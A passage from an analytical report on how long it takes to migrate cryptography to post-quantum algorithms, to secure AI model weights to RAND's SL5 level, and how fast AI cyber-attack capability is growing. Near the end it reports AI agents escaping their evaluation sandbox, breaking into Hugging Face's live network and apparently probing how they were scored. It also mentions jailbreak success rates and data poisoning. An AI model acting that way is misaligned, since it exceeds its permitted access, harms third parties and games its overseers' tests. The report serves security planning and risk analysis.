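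Website owners also have less to gain from adopting post-quantum certificates early than from adopting post-quantum key exchange, which protects a site's traffic at once. A post-quantum certificate gives no protection against a quantum forger while browsers still accept the old kind, because the forger can make an old-style certificate in the site's name. Cloudflare expects most owners to leave the new certificates off unless they perform nearly as well as today's, and warns that if they do, engineers may discover faults too late to fix them.

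### Equipment that cannot change

Some equipment can't run the new algorithms. The old algorithm may be built into the hardware, or the equipment may have too little memory, processing power or bandwidth. Barker and colleagues add that remote sensors and spacecraft are harder to upgrade because engineers can't easily reach them.

Replacing such equipment accounts for a large part of the US government's $7.1 billion estimate. That figure excludes national security systems, for which the military and intelligence agencies were preparing their own estimates. The civilian agencies produced the $7.1 billion estimate before they had finished counting their systems, and they must revise it every year.

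An owner that can't replace a machine in time can limit attackers' access to it. According to CBS News, the NSA's advisory of December 2026 recommends isolating and monitoring systems that owners cannot fix immediately. Isolation may work for a pump controller on a closed network, but not for a server that must accept connections from the public.

### Switching off the old algorithms

A system that supports a new algorithm may still accept the old one, which allows a downgrade attack, where an attacker tricks two parties into using the weakest method they both allow. SSLv3, a protocol for secure web connections, dates from 1996. Its successor, TLS, appeared in 1999, but browsers and servers kept SSLv3 so that they could still connect to old machines. In 2014 Google researchers described a downgrade attack called POODLE. The attacker interrupted a browser's attempts to connect over TLS until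 the browser tried SSLv3, then used a weakness in SSLv3 to steal login cookies. Goldberg and Voci write that operators took years after the attack to turn SSLv3 off.

An agency could add ML-KEM, a post-quantum key exchange, declare its systems migrated and still let an attacker on the network push connections back to the old key exchange. TLS 1.3 makes this harder because the server signs a record of the negotiation, which lets the browser detect any tampering. But software that retries failed connections with older settings can undo that protection. The protection also depends on the server's signature. Once quantum computers can forge it, an attacker could defeat the new encryption on new connections wherever browsers still trust the old signatures, although earlier recordings of connections that used ML-KEM would stay unreadable.

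Goldberg and Voci complain that the US order directs agencies to "transition" without defining the word. It could mean supporting the new algorithms, preferring them, or refusing the old ones. Only refusing the old ones removes the vulnerability, but owners most want to postpone this step because some customer or supplier will lose access. Barker and colleagues describe how administrators often keep an obsolete algorithm for years because they fear cutting somebody off. In its December advisory, the NSA does tell operators to find and remove unapproved encryption, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*.

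According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) report on Cloudflare's plans, once the old algorithms are gone, organisations must still replace any passwords and other credentials that they had exposed, since an attacker can use a recorded password for as long as it opens an account.

### The risk of moving too early

Migrating before the new defence is ready can also leave an organisation exposed. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, attracted engineers because its keys were very small. NIST kept it under consideration in July 2022, but within weeks two researchers at KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

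Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2018, but they combined it with X25519. When SIKE was broken, that traffic remained as safe as X25519 alone would have made it, although a quantum computer could still decrypt a recording of it. If they had used SIKE alone, anyone with a recording and a laptop could now read the traffic. A hybrid adds little overhead, and if the new algorithm is broken, the effort of deploying it is wasted but the older algorithm still protects the data.

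New schemes fail often. Cryptographers submitted 40 signature algorithms to a second NIST competition in 2023, and researchers had completely broken ten of them by the following February. Lattice cryptography dates from 1996 and is much better tested, but in April 2024 Yilei Chen claimed a quantum attack on related lattice problems, and experts took ten days to find the error. The attacks that Anthropic reported in November 2026 have no known error, but Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) says they would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run. SIKE's failure is therefore a good reason to use hybrids, but not to delay the move to post-quantum key exchange, because an organisation that waits keeps sending traffic that attackers can store.

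Moving early can also create compatibility problems. Some vendors generated ML-DSA private keys before engineers had agreed on a storage format, and discarded the short seeds from which the keys could be rebuilt. Almost everyone in the internet's standards body preferred storing only the seed, but the group had to accept three formats to accommodate those keys. Settling that question and one other took almost a year.

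### Making the next migration shorter

Crypto-agility could shorten Y for the next migration, which may come soon if attacks on lattices improve. Barker and colleagues describe how to build it in. A protocol should name its algorithms with identifiers, so that adding one doesn't require a new version of the protocol. Applications should ask a shared library to sign or encrypt, so that programmers can change the algorithm in one place. Devices need room for larger keys. Many have a fixed RSA key size, and their owners had to replace them when NIST raised the minimum from 1,024 to 2,048 bits in 2013. Certificates should expire and renew automatically, which retires old keys without anyone having to find them.

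Each extra algorithm a system supports adds code to test and another option that attackers could force a downgrade to. Vendors of one kind of VPN software each shipped their own post-quantum key exchange, and the incompatible products delayed migration by years, according to Goldberg and Voci. Web engineers agreed on a single hybrid key exchange, and it spread quickly. Good cryptographic agility therefore means making algorithms easy to replace while offering only a few at a time.

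Even a very agile organisation has to wait for its suppliers, auditors and customers. Cloudflare comes close to the best case. In December 2026 it brought its deadline for full post-quantum security forward from 2029 to 2027 because AI had sped up research on attacks (Cloudflare, 2026). If it meets that deadline, its migration will have taken nine years from its first trial.

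## How long would it take to secure model weights against states?

Few companies hold the weights of the most capable AI models, so protecting them involves far fewer parties than replacing the internet's cryptography. But the protection is harder to get. A bank that moves to ML-KEM can follow a finished standard and buy products that implement it, while a company that wants to protect its weights from a determined state needs chips and buildings that nobody yet supplies in the required form. The migration time, Y, therefore has to include developing some of the protection as well as installing it.

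### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of protection

Most discussion of the subject uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the grade of attacker each should stop.

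| Level | Attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2, professionals looking for easy targets | lone professional hackers, strong groups making little effort |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | criminal gangs, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
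| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | a handful of operations |

RAND defines each security level by the attacks a system can withstand. It also publishes a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it considers the minimum, including everything from the levels below. A company could implement every measure on the list and still not reach that level, and RAND does not offer the benchmarks as a certification standard. RAND's wording is also weaker for SL5, the highest level. A system at one of the first four levels can "likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces.

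| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | a few centrally managed places | physically separate machines with controlled connections | a completely isolated network, except for copies serving customers |
| Limits on copying | restrictive software interfaces | limits on output built into hardware | most communication disabled in hardware |
| Access to the machines | two locked doors or checkpoints | more guards, no personal devices nearby | supervision for everyone |
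| Hardware suppliers | reputable firms | audited products | in-house or extremely reliable sources only |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL3 largely defends against insiders, and against outsiders who have taken over an insider's account. Even authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 the defender relies on hardware instead of software at the critical points. In confidential computing, for example, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the SL4 storage rules. SL5 adds protection equivalent to what the US government gives its most sensitive secrets.

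An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer fails. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts a failure in any layer as a failure of the whole system. The number of layers doubles from two to four and then to eight, reflecting how many secret software flaws a state may hold at once.

RAND concludes that some of the SL5 work "may require years to implement", but doesn't say how many. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports that RAND thought the necessary measures, such as isolated research networks and hardware that never lets decrypted weights out, could take five years. That figure is second-hand, and seems to be how long the hardest measures could take, not an estimate for each security level.

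RAND said a company should normally finish one level before investing in the next, because the cost and effort rise steeply. But a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years should start the slow measures from the higher levels at the same time as the quick ones. RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

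### A standard for the slow parts

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, take up the advice about slow measures. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a project of Philip Reiner's Institute for Security and Technology that brings together engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but note that this does not imply endorsement. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

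This first version covers only long-lead requirements, measures that a company must start years before it needs them. SL5 also calls for most of the controls in existing high-security rules, which later versions will cover. The order makes sense because a company can tighten its password rules in a month, but it can't put up a shielded building or redesign a chip that quickly. If it leaves out the slow items, later work on the quick ones won't get it to SL5 on schedule.

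The argument for starting now depends on when the weights will become worth a state's best efforts to steal. Thiergart and colleagues expect that to happen when a company's models come close to doing AI research without people, because a thief could then use them to build better models. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor. They therefore want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which they say "requires starting now" because the slow measures take years.

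The standard doesn't say how long any control takes to implement, which makes the argument hard to check. Someone who accepts the 2028 date still cannot tell whether March 2026 was early, just in time or too late. The target left two to four years from March 2026, and a company that began only at the end of that year would have one to three.

#### Chips

Weights are normally encrypted in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them, so an attacker may target the chip. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) to stay secure even if an attacker controls the computer around them. The chip needs a built-in key that proves its identity, memory that the host computer can't read, encrypted links to other chips, and protection against physical tampering. It should also run only code with an approved signature.

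The manufacturer has to include these features before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory, so buyers have to make their case earlier, while it is planning the chip. This resembles the problem of the industrial controller with a verification key burned into it, except that no chip with all the right features is on sale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these features, but their memory isolation depends on the host's main processor, and Nvidia does not claim to protect against physical attacks.

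Software might remove one item from the list. An attacker who controls the host computer could combine authorised operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. One defence is firmware that accepts only approved sequences, but the chip maker must supply it. Alternatively, a company could prepare large, pre-checked blocks of code without the manufacturer and let the chip run only those. This would be more work for the company and would not help against someone who opens the chip.

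#### Buildings

Every room that holds a system connected to the SL5 network would have to follow the US intelligence agencies' construction rules for handling secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, even around the openings for power and cooling, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding stops the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a skilled eavesdropper can use to recover data. The racks that hold the weights need extra shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

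The standard calls for as much of this shielding as possible to be installed during construction. Rebuilding the walls around a working data centre would probably mean emptying it first. Any office that uses the network must meet the same rules, so a company could finish its data centre and still have no office where its researchers can use the network.

#### Enclaves with a narrow exit

The weights would stay in weight enclaves, which are small isolated networks inside the larger SL5 network, each in a single building. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so even a thief who had defeated every other defence would need a long time to copy out such a large file.

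In one of RAND's examples, an exit that passes 400 kilobytes an hour lets out about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so a one-terabyte model would take 285 years to steal. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a thief can round off the weights or take only some of them. At a tenth of the size, the theft would still take 28 years. These times depend on limiting the total data that leaves, though. RAND also suggests a monthly allowance of one gigabyte for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 could take the useful 100 gigabytes in two months.

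Thiergart and colleagues don't set a figure and list the right threshold as an open question. The limit takes years to introduce because companies would have to change how they train models. Two enclaves would not be allowed a direct network connection, so staff would have to carry large updates between them on encrypted disks when a training run spans several sites. The standard suggests, as a speculative example, synchronising such a run once a day, and notes that training across sites may prove infeasible. Researchers could also no longer write and run code interactively next to the weights, because all code would have to be tested and signed before it entered the enclave.

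#### Staff

The standard grades every job by its access to sensitive material. People in the top grade may enter the protected areas without an escort, but only in pairs. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, needs an escort from the top grade. A data centre that runs day and night would need a good number of top-grade staff before it opened.

Each of them would fill in a form modelled on the US security clearance form, and the company would interview their references and vet them again every 13 months. But a private company can't search government intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call its vetting "inherently limited" and think companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. Some state laws, including California's and Illinois's, may also restrict how closely an employer can monitor its staff. If new legislation is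 needed, the company can't control how long it takes to pass.

One requirement has no predictable lead time. Companies must screen all outside data for hidden instructions or poisoned examples that could make a model act against its owner, and Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an unsolved research problem. They require companies to quarantine the data and fund research, but concede that a breakthrough may not come.

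### Splitting Y in two

The SL5 Task Force aims for companies to be able to do the slow work in advance and then activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not propose that they operate at SL5 from now on. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its account of the project, gives a range of three to six months.

Migration time therefore has two parts:

Y = L + A

L is the time left on the long-lead work, and A is the time to activate. Much of the long-lead work can be done in parallel, so L is roughly the time the longest remaining task will take, not the sum of all the tasks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shielded building takes two years and suitable chips take three. If a company starts both today, L is three years, and if A is six months, Y is three and a half years. If it starts the building today but waits a year to start on the chips, Y is four and a half years. Once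 both are ready, Y stays at six months as long as the company keeps them ready.

Neither document breaks the six months into steps. Presumably the company would move its weights into the enclaves, cut the network's outside connections, bring in the vetted staff and enforce the rules on code. No company has tried this, so it is uncertain whether a large AI company could do it in half a year. Faults may not appear until people start working under the new rules. Cloudflare has the same worry about post-quantum certificates that website owners install late.

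Readiness also needs upkeep. Staff checks expire, and companies replace their chips as faster ones come out. If the next generation lacks the security features, a company that buys it goes back to waiting for a suitable design, even if its buildings are secure enough. It could then have an A of six months for its old machines and an L of several years for the machines that run its best model.

### Nevo's sprint

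Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's study, wants the US government to do much of the long-lead work. Nevo's essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a national programme lasting two to three years, with the White House coordinating the agencies. The programme would cover software, hardware, staff and buildings, along with supporting services such as quarterly tests in which government hackers try to break into AI companies as a foreign state would.

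Nevo also wants SL5 to be available as an option rather than used immediately, but he disagrees with the Task Force about who should provide it. The Task Force's standard lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. In Nevo's plan, the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead construction, the government would own the finished data centres, and public-private partnerships would run them like the energy department's national laboratories. He estimates that the full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

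The building programme has three steps: a feasibility study, small pilot facilities, and full-scale construction. The pilots would run finished models but not train new ones. If a company discovered after training that a model would be dangerous if stolen, the pilots could also house that model in an emergency. This could help shorten Y, because an existing model needs a safe place to run before the company needs a safe place to train the next one. But full-scale construction would begin only after successful pilots, and fitting all three steps into two or three years looks optimistic.

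| Source | What the time covers | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | some of the work for SL5 | "years" | conclusion from interviews |
| SecurityWeek | the same study's necessary measures | possibly five years | second-hand report |
| Thiergart and colleagues | long-lead work started in March 2026 | two to four years | target |
| Nevo | the national programme | two to three years | proposal |
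| SL5 Task Force | activation | three to six months | aim |

These figures support an L of roughly two to five years for a company starting from today's practice, and the low end requires most things to go well. None of them comes from timing a finished project. Cryptographers had better evidence for Y because they could look back at the migrations away from DES and SHA-1.

### Where developers stand

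AI companies publish promises about future security more readily than descriptions of their current security. Nevo's essay reviews 2025 documents from two of them. Google DeepMind planned SL2, which would not stop a crime syndicate or an insider, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measure, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may do more than they promised, and may have promised more since.

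Outside estimates are a little higher but are based on less evidence. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the Task Force, estimated in the talk *Security*, given some time after April 2025, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4. She added that some were still much further behind, and that none of this was "publicly stated anywhere". Few outsiders are better placed to judge, but this is one person's impression. Her Task Force thinks that on the present path companies will probably not have SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

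Even building a security team takes time. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older account, describes Anthropic's team growing from two part-time people to a few dozen in about two years. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger, including at least one with hands-on experience of carrying out or defending against state-level hacking.

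The standards that companies could follow are also unfinished. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do not properly cover checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that a company saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. It also warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the amount of data moving through an AI data centre. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first draft from July, compares these sites with older supercomputing centres and gives basic recommendations, but these fall well short of a standard for stopping a foreign intelligence service.

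### Can SL5 work, and is it worth the cost?

RAND's experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker. Others believed that no system could do much to hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, money spent on reaching SL5 would be wasted.

The first belief is hard to reconcile with how RAND built its levels. RAND placed each measure at the lowest level whose attacker could carry out the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers, so the SL3 list contains nothing aimed specifically at those eight. Those who trust SL3 would have to show that its general measures stop them as well. RAND's scores for state attackers are uncertain, though, because its experts disagreed far more about these scores than about those for criminals, and the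 best evidence is secret.

The claim that nothing can stop a top-priority operation is better supported. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers can also bribe staff or tamper with a chip in the factory. But weights are unusually large for a secret. A spy can memorise a password or photograph a document, but no one can memorise a terabyte, and hacking skill doesn't raise a hardware limit on outbound bandwidth. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too, with some calling it incredibly useful and others calling it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. It would also stop helping if much smaller models became dangerous. Even an imperfect SL5 would have some value, since a state that must use one of its few top-priority operations on one company's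 weights cannot use it elsewhere.

A stronger objection is that SL5 may be incompatible with how AI companies earn money. Customers reach a model over the internet, and RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard methods could defend a connected system against a capable state. In its SL5 benchmark, RAND exempts the copies that serve customers from isolation and calls for research into specialised hardware to protect them. The Task Force's network has no outside connections and supports only internal use. Thiergart and colleagues justify this by arguing that the most advanced models will earn more from research inside the company than from serving customers. If they are wrong, a company would have to choose between selling its best model and fully protecting it.

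SL5 would also slow research by limiting training across sites and interactive coding. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The Task Force's design tries to reduce the slowdown by applying the strictest rules only inside the enclaves. Models could still write and run experiments in confined environments on the wider SL5 network without people reviewing all of the code first.

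Nevo replies that preparing for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because a company can develop the tools and leave them unused until it needs them. That is mostly right about research, since the restrictions on daily work begin only when the company starts using the tools. It is less right about money, because somebody must pay for shielded buildings and better chips that may never serve their purpose, and that spending competes with other uses.

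Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't pay for enough of this themselves. They would bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spent heavily while its rivals did not would fall behind. Both are good reasons for government money or rules that bind every company equally. A separate RAND study on governing AI security also questions self-regulation, but warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep small firms out and weaken US competitiveness.

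Securing the weights would still leave the techniques behind a model exposed. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. Limiting how much data can leave the network does not prevent that. The Task Force's standard therefore treats research and software as critical assets too, which is one reason it extends the building rules and staff checks to researchers' offices.

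## How fast are AI-assisted attackers improving?

A company might need two to five years to reach SL5, which is fast enough only if dangerous attackers take at least that long to appear. In the quantum case, Z is the time until somebody builds a machine that nobody is known to have today. For weights, a few states can probably already mount the operations that SL5 should stop, and AI may greatly increase the number of groups that can. Z is therefore the time until a group with modest resources can use AI to mount operations that now require a state.

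This won't happen on one day. Stealing weights from a careful company takes several abilities, and AI models are acquiring them at different speeds. In rough order of difficulty, an AI-assisted group would have to be able to:

- take over a small network with weak security
- take over a well-secured network that nobody is watching
- do the same while evading a security team
- get a very large file out through a restricted exit, or get past guards, locks and loyal staff

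A model may pass one of these thresholds in a laboratory months before a group with modest resources can obtain a comparable model, and even longer before anyone uses one in a real theft.

### How long a task can a model finish?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes the most useful measurements. Its May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, describes how it tests models on self-contained problems that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each problem. It timed experts on more than a third of the problems and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Each model attempts the problems with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI then calculates the length of task, measured in expert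 time, that the model would complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

AISI estimates how quickly this length doubles by fitting an exponential curve to the best models of each period. Its estimate was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, with the later estimate counting from late 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. At the slower rate, task length grows a little under threefold in a year, and at the faster rate almost sixfold. Leaving out any one model moved the faster estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

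Two models then beat both estimates by a wide margin. AISI's set contains only six problems that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or 23 months at 4.7 months each, but Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough, because six problems are very few and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at the time.

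AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, because its problems had become too easy. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. They test whether a model can carry out a plan with many steps, while the short problems test one skill at a time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must take control of all of it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

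In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May post reports 3.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, which makes it the nearest public equivalent to an attack on an AI developer. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network separates its corporate, management and research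 systems, encrypts or signs internal traffic, and has a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on each machine. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for the models to find. Their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no hints.

| Range | Model | Published | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
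| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
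| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated fault. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs.

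AI models solved the Zero Energy test sooner than AISI, which built it, had expected. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Scores on The Last Ones, another test range, didn't predict the result either. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on The Last Ones in an earlier comparison but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its successor succeeded in every attempt it finished.

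OpenAI had reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra before AISI published. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the top level for cyber risk in its safety rules. It confirmed the rating when it released the model in September. OpenAI says a Critical model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also tightened its own security, with stricter isolation and encryption of the model's saved copies. AISI considers its results consistent with the rating for both Astra models.

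### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones had no security team, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems to respond to alerts. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.

Zero Energy was also easier than its designers intended because of a configuration error. AISI, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explains that the error gave the models access to internal systems at the start, though no login credentials. This let them skip part of the work of breaking in. AISI plans to test the next version with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

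AI may be improving most slowly at evading security teams. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model's average success rate on short challenges in finding and exploiting flaws was 100 per cent, up from 85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its rate in evading detection was 52 per cent, up from 51. Irregular also found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, but Zero Energy had gaps that a fully hardened target might not have. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, is similarly cautious in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He doesn't think the tests prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

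Stealing weights also takes more steps than the tests required. Zero Energy ended when the model gained control of the research systems, so the model did not have to copy out any data, let alone a terabyte through a restricted outbound connection. None of AISI's ranges involves bribing an engineer, tampering with a chip in a factory or walking into a data centre.

Other limits of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI expects a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide would improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read them as "a floor, not a ceiling". Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This is a fair point about ordinary companies, but it applies less to AI developers, who have more reason to invest in security.

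For these reasons, nobody can convert a task length into one of RAND's grades of attacker. The grades cover an operation's money, staff and access as well as its skill, while task length measures only skilled work on problems that one expert could finish alone. If someone tried the conversion anyway, they might start with the 1,000 or so people whom Thiergart and colleagues assign to a top-grade operation, who would work roughly two million hours in a year. Getting there from a 12-hour task takes about 17 doublings, or nearly seven years at 4.7 months each. That estimate is too long in one respect, because many copies of a model can share the work, and too short in another, because computer skill alone doesn't give an attacker insiders or physical access.

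### When a modest group could use it

AISI tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. In ordinary use, the models refuse many requests and OpenAI monitors accounts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still succeeds, so a persistent attacker would probably get some help, though perhaps not for a whole attack.

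Safeguards like these do not prevent misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. AISI found that in 2025 such models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. In its later comparison on 70 tasks, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released 4 to 5 months earlier, according to The Decoder. They were further behind on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

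A lag of 4 to 6 months after GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 would put a comparable open model between January and March 2027. Haigh uses the same lag but expects one "during 2027", which allows for more delay. That seems sensible, because AISI cautions that it can't predict from its comparison whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, and the ranges are closer to a real attack than the short tasks are. Even so, a company planning for 2028 should assume that criminals will have something like today's best models with the safeguards removed.

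### What has happened outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely, the first large-scale case it knew of. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes it as the point when AI went from assisting hackers to operating in their place, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, sells cyber services and uses the case to argue for more spending on them. The campaign is good evidence that AI can replace much of an operation's skilled labour. It is weaker evidence of what modest groups can do, because amateurs rarely carry out espionage on that scale.

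The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is in some ways stronger evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a cyber evaluation, discovered new flaws and broke into Hugging Face's live network. No person had chosen the target or directed the work, and the company had real staff running the network. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. But the agents had a leading laboratory's computing power, which a modest group would lack. Hugging Face also disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, so the agents had not gone unnoticed for long.

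Attacks by criminals and states have since become more common, or at least more visible. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on UK organisations since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers connect a model to ordinary hacking tools so that it can plan steps, examine the results and try again. These attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that they exploited old weaknesses and did nothing an ordinary attacker could not have done before. So far, AI has mostly let existing attackers do more of the same, which threatens badly run organisations much more than those that have fixed the old weaknesses.

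Governments are quick to blame AI for cyberattacks, sometimes with little public evidence. When an attack in late November shut down online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that it was "an AI-enabled attack". Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham did not describe the attack, and that Downing Street said only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools. A fast attack may well have used AI, but conventional automated tools are fast too.

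### A new trend or the old one?

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from how the tests work. In a range, one failed step can end the whole attempt, so a steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden jump in the success rate. Suppose a model has to complete 32 steps and succeeds at each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will finish about 3 per cent of its attempts, but at 99 per cent per step it will finish about 72 per cent.

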